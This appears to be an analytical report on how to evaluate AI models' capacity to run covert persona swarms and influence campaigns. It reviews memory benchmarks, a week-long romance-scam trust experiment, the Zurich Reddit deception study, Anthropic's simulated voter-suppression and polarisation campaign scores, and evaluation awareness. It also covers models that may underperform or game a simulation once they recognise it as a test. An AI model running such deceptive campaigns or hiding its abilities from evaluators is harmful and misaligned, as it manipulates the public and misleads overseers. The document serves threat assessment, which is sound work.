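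Scores on Memora mostly fell as the conversation history grew. The best system for remembering, a memory tool called A-Mem, scored 71.8 out of 100 on one week of conversations and 40.8 on three months. On questions that require reasoning across sessions, the best score fell from 30 to 11. The memory tools all used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so these scores probably understate what an operator could achieve in late 2026. The decline is more informative than the scores themselves, although newer models might decline less.

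People don't always announce that something has changed. Suppose the neighbour has complained about the bypass for weeks, then mentions that her son has a job with the firm that will build it. She may no longer enjoy jokes about the firm, though she never says so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. A user mentions a life event that has changed some of their preferences, but doesn't state the new preferences. One of the five answer choices fits the old preference.

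The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. All 25 chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Two of the newest models could find the relevant event but failed to infer the change from it. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't improve their accuracy, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised it by 11 to 22 points.

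The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only the questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. It is also often sensible to guess that a preference hasn't changed. The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks, and only 17.5% of the planned events that took place clearly changed the preferences linked to them. A real friend who was unsure might just ask, so a test of Marta should accept a reply that tactfully checks whether the neighbour still opposes the road.

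### Using a memory at the right moment

Jia and colleagues compared how well models answer questions about their shared history with a user and how well they act on that history. Their test, MemReal-Bench, has 511 direct questions and 310 situations in which a character should use the history without being directly prompted. Models wrote the dialogues based on patterns from a month of real users' chats. When the researchers gave a model exactly the facts it needed, it answered 96.7% of the direct questions correctly but used the facts properly in only 50.7% of the situations. It did worst when it had to work out which of a user's preferences applied, failing in 28 of 35 cases.

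The researchers' memory system raised proper use to 59%, while three existing systems scored between 29% and 35%. In a sample of 90 replies, the model judge agreed with human raters on 93% of the answers to direct questions but only 80% of the replies to situations. Proper use is therefore harder than answering direct questions, and also harder to score.

MemReal-Bench rewards using the past, but most messages don't require it. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten real people's conversations with an AI companion, totaling 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on something outside the current thread. At that rate, if Marta's contacts sent her 273 messages, only about nine would require her to remember something from outside the thread. Sampling messages at random would therefore hardly test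 recall, so an evaluator has to add messages that require it.

An overall score can also hide a failure to remember. Retrieving the five most recent messages found a needed message in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of cases where that message was far back. Evaluators should report results for those cases separately.

Models were also poor at judging when the past mattered. A detector model that read a message and the three before it did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. When the researchers gave a model ten earlier messages, whether or not they were relevant, it brought up the past in 60.8% of cases where nothing called for it. Labelling earlier messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns" made the model 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to use them.

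Ten people are too few to represent companion users, and two of them wrote or received 73% of the messages. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have referred to the past less often than friends do. The exact 3.4% figure may not apply to Marta, but the evaluator still needs to measure how often she uses a memory when the situation calls for it and how often she brings one up when it doesn't.

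Users' accounts can help in writing the rubric. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user was pleased when a companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried, because the question referred to something they had shared. Two days after the same user had been feeling low, the companion asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke. Another user objected when a companion kept returning to a painful experience she was trying to leave behind. A rubric for Marta could therefore reward specific follow-up questions and deduct points for bad timing or for bringing up a subject the user wants to leave behind.

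With many personas, the evaluator also has to check that no persona uses information given only to another. For example, the apprentice should never ask about an operation the neighbour mentioned only to Marta. MemReal-Bench applies the same rule to group chats, where each character can use only the conversations visible to it.

### A week with a hidden model

A neighbour may trust Marta despite a few lapses, or distrust her even though she remembers everything. The closest experiment to Marta's situation comes from research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months building emotional closeness with a victim by text message, then steer the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the trust-building part of the scam.

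The researchers told volunteers they would text two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One was really a model, running in a scaffold that handled its memory and message timing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both kinds of partner kept the conversation platonic and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

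Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished. They trusted the model more than the human on a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The model's lead was clearest in emotional trust, while its lead in perceived reliability could have been due to chance. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) installed the model's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's.

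This is good evidence that an older model in a suitable scaffold could win people's trust for a week. The evidence that it did better than people is weaker. The human partners did the job as part of their regular work and had much less practice than real scammers. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, which might explain part of the difference. The volunteers had to keep talking, whereas Marta's neighbour could stop replying at any time.

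The model sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself again, but volunteers accepted a simple excuse about being forgetful. A persona may therefore not need perfect recall to keep someone's trust, at least for a week. Some volunteers briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves they were wrong.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but some volunteers may have had doubts that they never mentioned. To test this, a future study could give volunteers a longer questionnaire before the reveal and include a question about how human each partner seemed.

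### Turing tests

In a Turing test, people know that they might be talking to a machine and try to catch it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports on experiments with nearly 500 people, who each chatted with a person and a model at the same time and then said which was the person. When told to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of its games and Llama 3.1 405B in 56%. Without a character to play, they passed in 36% and 38%. The games lasted five minutes, or 15 in a replication.

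People also struggled to tell models from people in other versions of the test. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a model. They guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would give a model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This small sample gives no sign that models are easier to detect in a smaller language.

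Marta would probably still have trouble passing as human on a phone call. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. Voice systems may well have improved since.

Marta's neighbours have no particular reason to suspect her, which makes her task easier than a Turing test in that respect. But they can compare what she says today with what she said in March, which nobody can do with a stranger, and this makes her task harder. They can also ask her about the town. The UC San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could quiz each other about campus life, so a test of Marta should include contacts who have this kind of local knowledge.

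### Companion users over months

Studies of companion apps cover much longer periods. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises earlier interviews with users, who had come to trust their companions more over time and disclose more to them. It also describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who began with more trust in the chatbot became more dependent on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that such a relationship takes about a week of regular contact to form. If so, the romance-scam experiment ended at about the time a relationship would have formed.

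*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Users who kept up the companionship tended to have lower well-being later, which the paper attributes to spending less time with other people. The cause remains uncertain because the study was not an experiment and nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. But the result matters for ethics, because a long test could harm people even if the persona asks nothing of them.

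An AI companion may not help someone as much as another person would. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews one study in which companions relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and another in which daily texting with a randomly assigned person helped more than texting with an AI. In the second study, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the AI may have had no memory between sessions.

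Memory seems to matter to people who use companions for a long time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that failures of memory and continuity are among their main complaints. Their experience shows that people can stay attached to a model for months. But because they all know that their companion is an AI, it can't show whether someone would keep believing that Marta is a retired nurse.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

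Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on people without their knowledge or consent. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the bots took on various false identities, many of them convincing. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, in 2025.

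According to iAfrica, the researchers claimed in a draft of their results that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. They also wrote in the draft that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The researchers suggested that networks of AI accounts could go unnoticed in online communities.

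These claims deserve caution because the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so outsiders can't check the analysis properly. Human comments are also an uneven baseline, since many people on a forum reply quickly without trying hard to persuade anyone. Readers may also have had suspicions and kept quiet, especially on a forum with strict civility rules.

Reddit's software seems to have detected the accounts better than its users did. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of 404 Media's first report, says that automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's posts from others without telling its owner. An evaluator should therefore test detection by people and by platforms separately. The experiment measured persuasion in forum debates,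 and the reported results do not show whether anyone formed a lasting relationship with a persona.

The condemnation was mainly about consent. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent and donated their data. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also complained that the researchers had started tailoring comments to individual users without a new ethics review. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

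The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that studying AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by this approval, although the principal investigator received a warning. The moderators did not object to all research of this kind, and pointed to an OpenAI study that avoided deceiving anyone by using an offline archive of the forum.

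### Which human tests are ethical

The romance-scam experiment also deceived people, but in a very different way. The table compares it with the Zurich experiment and the study of real companion users.

| Study | What people agreed to | What they didn't know | What the AI tried to do | How they found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | A week of chats with two partners, with anonymised records | One partner was a model | Build trust and get them to install a harmless app | The researchers told them immediately afterwards and offered to delete their data |
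| Behnam and colleagues | Research use and release of their chats | Nothing comparable, since they knew they were using an AI | Ordinary companionship | Not applicable |
| University of Zurich | Nothing | The study existed, and AI wrote the comments | Change their opinions | The forum's moderators told the community afterwards |

Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed the deception because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, the experiment would have been pointless if participants had known about it, and no design without deception could answer the question. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, monitored messages for warning signs, had staff review the chats twice a day and set rules for stopping. Participants could withdraw without penalty.

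Reasonable minimum conditions for a test of Marta are that people know they are in a study, the goal is harmless, and the debriefing comes promptly and includes a chance to withdraw their data. The Zurich case shows that approval from a committee isn't enough by itself. It also helps if the committee is independent, and Behnam and colleagues acknowledge that theirs belonged to the company that held the data.

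Consent also has to cover the people volunteers talk about. If a volunteer tells Marta about her husband's operation, his medical history ends up in the researchers' records without his consent. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving volunteers invented facts to mention, though this makes the conversation less natural.

Deceiving volunteers can hurt them, even in a careful study. After the debriefing, one of the 22 volunteers said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues limited the study to seven days partly to avoid deeper attachment. A 13-week study with the same deception would be very hard to justify, because people would have much more time to become attached.

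An evaluator could instead tell volunteers at the start that some of the people they will meet over the next three months may be AI. This is more honest, but it makes volunteers suspicious, as judges are in a Turing test. If they still trust Marta after three months, that is strong evidence of the model's ability. If they don't, the model may still have that ability, because a neighbour who hadn't been warned might trust her.

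Ethical limits on the persona's goal raise a similar problem. The persona can recommend a free app or argue for one of two imaginary road schemes, but it shouldn't secretly try to change how someone votes. People may be easier to persuade about an imaginary road than about one that would run through their own allotment. Screening also removes people in distress, who may be the most vulnerable to a false friend, and paid volunteers keep chatting when others would have lost interest. Evaluators therefore have to use simulated users to study the most dangerous questions, such as whether fifty personas could turn a town against a road.

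## Testing a whole campaign in a simulated social network

A campaign run through fifty personas could fail even if the personas were consistent, distinct and attentive to their neighbours. The model running them might keep relying on accounts that a platform has already banned, send half of its personas into the same thread on the same evening, or spend three weeks on an argument that nobody answers. These failures appear only when one model runs the whole campaign. Testing this on a real town would be unethical, so evaluators use a simulated social network, in which software stands in for the platforms and a language model plays the residents.

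Anthropic has published the most direct test of this kind. In September 2026 it reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored close to the maximum. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 at running a covert campaign, but above its predecessor, Opus 5. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, whose system card again covers influence campaigns. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the model the world's most powerful. The scores below run only to September, so they may understate what the newest model can do.

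### One simulated campaign, step by step

The procedure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The model receives a goal and runs a campaign that lasts several weeks in the simulation. Built-in obstacles, such as account bans, test whether it can change its plans and keep the campaign going. The model gets up to 32 points for how well it carried out the campaign.

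The test has two scenarios. In one, the model imitates a grassroots movement to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it tries to inflame existing divisions between groups within a country.

Each scenario has three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. A model makes eight attempts at each level, so a full test of both scenarios takes 48 campaigns. For each scenario, Anthropic reports the median score of the eight attempts at the hardest level.

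The card doesn't give the number of personas, platforms or weeks for any difficulty level, so it's hard to relate the scores to real operations. The hardest level could be ten personas for three weeks or, as in the core test, a hundred for 13 weeks, which would be much harder. Publishing these numbers would help other evaluators a lot, with little benefit to operators.

The levels also change three things at once. If a model does worse at the hardest level, the cause could be the extra personas, platforms or weeks. An evaluator could instead raise one setting at a time and keep the other two at their easiest values. With two harder values for each setting, that makes seven combinations including the easiest, or 56 campaigns per scenario instead of 24. Varying only the number of personas would still take 24 campaigns, and would show whether the model plays Marta less well when it has ninety-nine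 other people to play.

### The scores

All four models in the table are helpful-only versions, and the maximum in each scenario is 32.

| Model | Voter suppression | Share of maximum | Polarisation | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 58% | 22.0 | 69% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 75% | 23.5 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 73% | 26.0 | 81% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 92% | 28.5 | 89% |

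Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher in one scenario and 5 points higher in the other than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. Of the two middle models, Mythos 5 is half a point ahead of Opus 5 on voter suppression but 2.5 points behind on polarisation, so a single scenario is a poor basis for ranking models of similar ability.

Anthropic's verdicts on the two models differ more than the models' scores do. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only version was still well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation. It placed Mythos 5.1 within the range associated with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, though it called that result inconclusive. The models' scores differ by only 2.5 points in the polarisation scenario, and by six points in the other. Outsiders can't tell whether the 2.5 points represent a large difference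 in ability or whether the six-point gap mattered more, because they don't know which points Opus 5 lost.

The ranking of Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the model scored between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in both scenarios, its polarisation score was between 26 and 28.5. "Slightly less capable" might then mean a difference of a point or less, which could easily be chance.

### Eight attempts and one median

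The more a model's score varies between attempts, the more of a gap could be due to chance, and the card doesn't report how much scores varied. The median of eight scores is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so it barely depends on how bad the worst attempts were. The two invented models below have the same median as Mythos 5.1 had on voter suppression.

| Invented model | Eight scores in order | Median | Mean |
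|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 28, 29, 29, 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Erratic | 6, 8, 9, 29, 30, 30, 31, 31 | 29.5 | 21.75 |

The erratic model's campaign collapses in three of eight attempts. An operator with one chance before the bypass vote would much prefer the reliable model, while an operator targeting twenty towns might accept some failures. A threat assessment should distinguish the two models, which it can't do using the median.

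The individual scores would also show how precise the median is. Each new attempt has about an even chance of landing above or below the model's true median. The true median lies below the second-lowest of eight scores only if no more than one attempt landed below it. That happens in 9 of the 256 equally likely patterns, and the same is true at the other end. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score therefore contains the true median with a probability of about

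$$1 - 2 \times \frac{1 + 8}{2^8} \approx 0.93$$

This range is 29 to 30 for the reliable model and 8 to 31 for the erratic one, which is so wide that it is nearly useless. Eight attempts are enough for a reliable model but far too few for an erratic one, so an evaluator should check the spread of the first eight results before deciding whether to run more.

### What a high score can hide

Anthropic calls the result a "campaign execution score", but the card does not list the criteria behind it. The design suggests that the score mostly reflects whether the model can plan a campaign, operate its accounts and recover from setbacks. The test is useful because separate tests of consistency, distinctness and relationship maintenance don't measure these parts of running a malicious swarm.

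The score is much weaker evidence about the personas. A model with 29.5 of the 32 points has lost only 2.5, but outsiders can't tell where. If two points were for persona quality, the model could have lost both. Marta might have started mentioning daughters she didn't have before, and her fellow campaigners might all have sounded like her, with little effect on the total. If ten points were for persona quality, a score of 29.5 would mean that the personas were mostly good.

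An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by reporting several measures from the same campaign alongside the total.

| Measure | What to record | Example from the bypass campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | Contradictions per hundred messages, at each level of difficulty | Marta still has two sons when the model runs fifty personas |
| Distinctness | Share of persona pairs that a detector links, compared with pairs of residents | The apprentice doesn't sound like Marta |
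| Relationship maintenance | Proper uses of earlier contact, and missed or misplaced ones | Marta asks about the knee operation after it has happened |
| Adaptation | Whether the plan changes after a setback, and whether the change fits the cause | The model notices that residents have stopped replying |
| Autonomy | Every human intervention, with its length and purpose | The operator corrects one wrong date in week four |

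The first three measures still matter here, even if the model did well on them separately. During a campaign, the model has to follow the metrics, respond to bans and write for every other persona as well as Marta, so the quality of each persona may suffer. Comparing Marta's error rate here with her error rate in the single-persona test shows whether it does, and by how much.

A model can run a campaign without achieving the campaign's aim. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 can run influence campaigns, but that nobody has established how effective it is against real people.

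### The earlier version of the test

The test first appeared in April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. That version already used helpful-only models and simulated platforms with obstacles. Anthropic reported the share of tasks completed that spring, but changed the method when it released Opus 5.

The newer scores are not comparable with the spring results, even as percentages, because the newer scores count points on a rubric and the spring results count completed tasks. Mythos 5 got 75% of the points on voter suppression, and Mythos Preview completed "more than half" of the tasks in spring. Completing half of the spring tasks might have been harder or easier than earning three quarters of the newer points, so any apparent trend would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

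The usual solution is to run some older models on the newer version. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it had released before it changed the method, so the scores of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 can be compared. An evaluator would need to run several models on both versions to convert scores from one to the other, because the change might help some models more than others. Suppose a weak model scores 50% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while a strong model goes from 70% to 90%. Adding five points to every old score would then put the strong model 15 points too low.

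### When a test has no room left

Saturation affects comparisons with future models as well as the verdict on Mythos 5.1, because equal improvements look smaller near a maximum.

One way to see the effect is to divide the points a model won by the points it lost. On voter suppression, Mythos 5 won 24 points and lost 8, a ratio of 3. Mythos 5.1 won 29.5 and lost 2.5, a ratio of 11.8, which is almost four times as high. If its successor raised the ratio by the same factor again, it would reach

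$$11.8 \times \frac{11.8}{3} \approx 46.4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 32 \times \frac{46.4}{46.4 + 1} \approx 31.3 \text{ points}$$

An improvement that added 5.5 points last time would now add 1.8. With eight attempts and some variation between them, an evaluator could easily miss it. The exact figure depends on using the ratio to measure ability, which is only one possible scale.

The highest achievable score may also be lower than 32. A criterion might be ambiguous, conflict with another, or depend on an event that the simulation rarely produces. Every model would then lose those points. Reading the transcripts of the best attempts should show whether the lost points come from the model's mistakes or from faults in the test.

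A high score can also mean that the task was easy. A mediocre campaign will do well if the simulated platforms seldom catch anything, the residents believe whatever they read and the scoring is lenient. Sonnet 5 lost more than 40% of the points on voter suppression, so the test isn't trivial for every recent model. To find out how a crude campaign would score, an evaluator could have a simple program post prewritten messages on a fixed schedule and grade it with the same rubric. If the program got 16 points, Sonnet 5's 18.5 would have closed only 16% of the gap between the program and a perfect score, while Mythos 5.1 would have closed 84%.

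More personas, more platforms and longer campaigns would leave room for scores to rise, at least for a while. One option is the harder test proposed earlier, with 300 personas over 40 weeks. Error rates would stay useful longer than points, because a rubric that gives one point for "personas stay consistent" can't distinguish one contradiction in a hundred messages from one in ten thousand. Anthropic is working on a new version that it intends to be more realistic. That seems more important than making the current one harder, because a harder simulation would still have simulated residents.

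### Claude as the neighbours

In Anthropic's test, a Claude model tries to influence simulated people who are also played by Claude. The models playing these people may overlook habits they share with the model being tested, just as a model used as a judge can. Using another developer's model to play them would probably solve only part of the problem.

Simulated residents also pay more attention than real ones. A simulated resident reads the posts the software supplies and reacts as requested, while a real resident may be at work, have muted the group or scroll past. The influence-as-a-service network of 2025 kept up more than a hundred personas and never went viral, which suggests that getting noticed is a large part of running such a campaign. An evaluator could measure what share of posts in a real town forum's archive got no reply, and make the simulated residents inattentive enough to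 match it.

Trust is harder to simulate, which is one reason Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A simulated neighbour can write that she trusts Marta, but she has nothing to lose by it. If she still opposes the bypass a month later, that may be because the software stored her opinion and put it back into her instructions, in which case the test would be measuring her memory system.

These differences can push the score in either direction. Models trained to be agreeable may be easier to persuade than people, which would raise the score. But they may also be better informed about bots and more likely to look for them than Marta's neighbours, which would lower it. A score against simulated users is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model could do to a real town.

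Evaluators can check simulated users against past experiments with people. In the romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, for example, about ten of 22 volunteers installed the model's app. An evaluator could give simulated volunteers the same instructions and the same kind of partners, then count how many install it. If nearly all or none do, the simulated volunteers are poor stand-ins for people.

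This check is useful but imprecise. With only 22 volunteers, the true rate for the model's app could plausibly be from 27% to 65%, so simulated users could differ a lot from real people and still pass. Even a close match in a seven-day study with a harmless goal would be weak evidence that simulated users respond like real people to three months of political persuasion, so evaluators would need several such comparisons on different tasks.

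Part of the campaign score may still be sound even if the simulated residents are unrealistic. How gullible Marta's neighbours are has little effect on whether she contradicts herself, or on the model's ability to keep a schedule or notice a ban. But it almost entirely determines whether residents trust her or change their minds. An evaluator should total these two groups of points separately, so that doubts about the residents affect only the points that depend on them.

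### Models that recognise a test

The tested model may also realise that the town is fake, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic measures this in a separate, general audit of its models' behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviews each transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

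These figures don't apply directly to the campaign test, which uses different tasks and helpful-only models. A simulated social network could be easier or harder to recognise than the situations in the audit. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Recognising the test could shift a model's campaign score in either direction. The model might hold back and look less capable than it is. This is a minor worry for Mythos 5.1, which could have hidden at most 2.5 points on voter suppression and 3.5 on polarisation, but it matters more for a model that scores 18. Anthropic found no cases of deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company, though that use mostly involved a different kind of work.

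The model might also score too high. If it works out that its neighbours are simulated, it may learn what they respond to and neglect things that only real people would notice. For instance, it could repeat one successful message far more often than users of a real forum would tolerate. An evaluator can look for this by reading the model's reasoning and by having people who use such forums review a sample of its posts. The evaluator can also run the same campaign in a cruder and a more realistic version of the town. If the model behaves very differently in the two, its score depends on how realistic the simulation is.

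### Tracing a result to its cause

Suppose that opposition to the bypass rises from 40% to 52% of simulated residents during Marta's campaign. Some or all of that rise might have happened without the campaign, because the residents also talk to one another and read the same local news. The evaluator should therefore run the town again with the same residents and news but without the fifty accounts. If opposition still rises to 49%, the campaign accounts for only three of the twelve points.

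Both versions will vary from run to run, so the comparison needs several pairs. If *Y* is the final share of residents who oppose the road, the estimated effect over *k* pairs is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(Y_i^{\text{campaign}} - Y_i^{\text{no campaign}}\right)$$

One of the few advantages a simulation has over a real town is that an evaluator can replay the same three months without the campaign. The difference between the two runs is still an effect on simulated people, so an evaluator shouldn't present it as a forecast for a vote.

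If the software keeps a complete log, including which posts each resident read before changing position, the evaluator can replay the campaign without Marta's posts. If the same residents still change their minds, she made little difference. The evaluator can also use the log to find where a failed campaign went wrong. A low score might come from very different weaknesses, such as failing to notice one ban in week two or making hundreds of small contradictions in week nine.

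An evaluator could also use the logs to test detection, by mixing the posts from a finished simulated campaign with archived posts by real residents and running several detectors on the mixture. This wouldn't measure persuasion, because the archived residents can't answer Marta. But it would be a fairer test of whether her account stands out than a search among simulated residents. In the Telegram study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, simulated neighbours made a campaign harder to detect.

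## Estimating months from shorter tests

The core test takes 13 weeks per model when run in real time, which is longer than the gap between the releases of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Evaluators therefore have to estimate three months of behaviour from a shorter test, which requires an assumption about how errors build up.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

The simplest assumption is that every message has the same small chance of containing a serious contradiction, whatever came before it. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000, and a talkative persona writes 20 messages a day, including private ones. It writes 1,800 messages in 90 days, and the probability that none of them contains a serious contradiction is

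$$0.999^{1800} \approx 0.17$$

At the core test's three messages a day for 13 weeks, the probability would be 76%. For the busy persona to have a 90% chance, its error rate must be much lower:

$$1 - 0.9^{1/1800} \approx \frac{1}{17{,}000}$$

A few thousand good messages can't show this, because a worse model could produce them by luck. For 95% confidence, the evaluator needs *n* messages without an error, where a model that errs once in 17,000 messages would get through all *n* only 5% of the time:

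$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{17{,}000}\right)^{n} = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad n \approx 51{,}000$$

Many good models would fail this test. A model that makes errors at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 51,000 messages without one. To allow one error, an evaluator needs about 81,000 messages.

An imperfect judge also raises the number of messages needed. With a judge that catches 60% of contradictions and wrongly flags 3% of consistent messages, as in the earlier example, the evaluator needs about 85,000 messages, and people must check about 2,550 false alarms. The judge may also get worse as the history grows. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that model judges had more trouble locating the first error in the longest records of agents' work. If the same happens with Marta, her later weeks will look more consistent than they are.

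The main weakness in estimating months from shorter tests is treating a message from week one as evidence about week twelve. Collecting enough messages is a smaller obstacle, since a hundred personas writing 20 messages a day reach 51,000 within 26 days.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the same assumption about agents doing technical work. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. A constant hazard rate fit the results fairly well. With a constant rate, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work, where minutes are measured by how long a person would need. One explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole.

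An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. A persona that errs once in 1,000 messages has a half-life of 693 messages, or about 35 days at 20 messages a day. Its chance of having made no errors falls to 90% after about five days, a seventh of the half-life.

The assumption of a constant failure rate roughly matched the measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, which under this assumption implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that the 80% level was at 15 minutes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord suggested that they might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

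Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of getting through *n* units of work without failing is

$$S(n) = e^{-(n/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the work goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

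The shape greatly affects the extrapolation. Suppose 76% of personas get through a two-week test of 280 messages without a serious contradiction. The table shows what this implies for 1,800 messages.

| How the hazard changes | κ | Personas with no serious contradiction after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 43% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 17% |
| Rises | 1.5 | 1% |

Marta's risk of error could plausibly fall or rise over time. Her first days may be the riskiest, because the model is still inventing details that her description leaves out. But the number of earlier messages she could contradict grows from nine at her tenth message to 1,799 at her 1,800th.

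METR's data may not show whether the hazard rises or falls over time, even for technical tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same could happen with personas. Suppose half of them err on average once in 500 messages and half once in 5,000, and none ever changes. Most of the error-prone personas soon make their first error, which leaves mainly reliable ones among those that haven't yet erred. The error rate in this remaining group therefore falls from about 1 in 900 messages at the start to 1 in 3,700 after 1,800 messages. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that individual personas become more reliable with time.

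Running each persona several times helps separate the two explanations, because a persona that is harder to play will tend to fail in every run. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several leading models, the hazard seemed to rise.

That analysis assumes the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's own experiments show this can be false. Qwen3-8B did chains of simple arithmetic in a short version and a version twice as long, with identical first 24 steps. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop.

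Arithmetic is very different from conversation, but the problem could easily affect Marta. If her instructions contain a plan for all 13 weeks, she may do worse in the first two weeks than she would in a separate two-week test. An evaluator can check this by running the same personas in both tests and comparing how well they do at the end of week two.

Very high reliability is the hardest to extrapolate. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), says that the data were too limited to measure confidently the length of tasks that agents can complete with 95% success. Ord notes that the task length for 99% success is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's preferred curve, and the data are insufficient to tell which curve is right. An evaluator who needs personas to last three months with 90% reliability should not rely on a curve fitted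 mainly to tasks that agents fail about half the time.

### Errors that cluster, and errors that nobody notices

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in their context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps.

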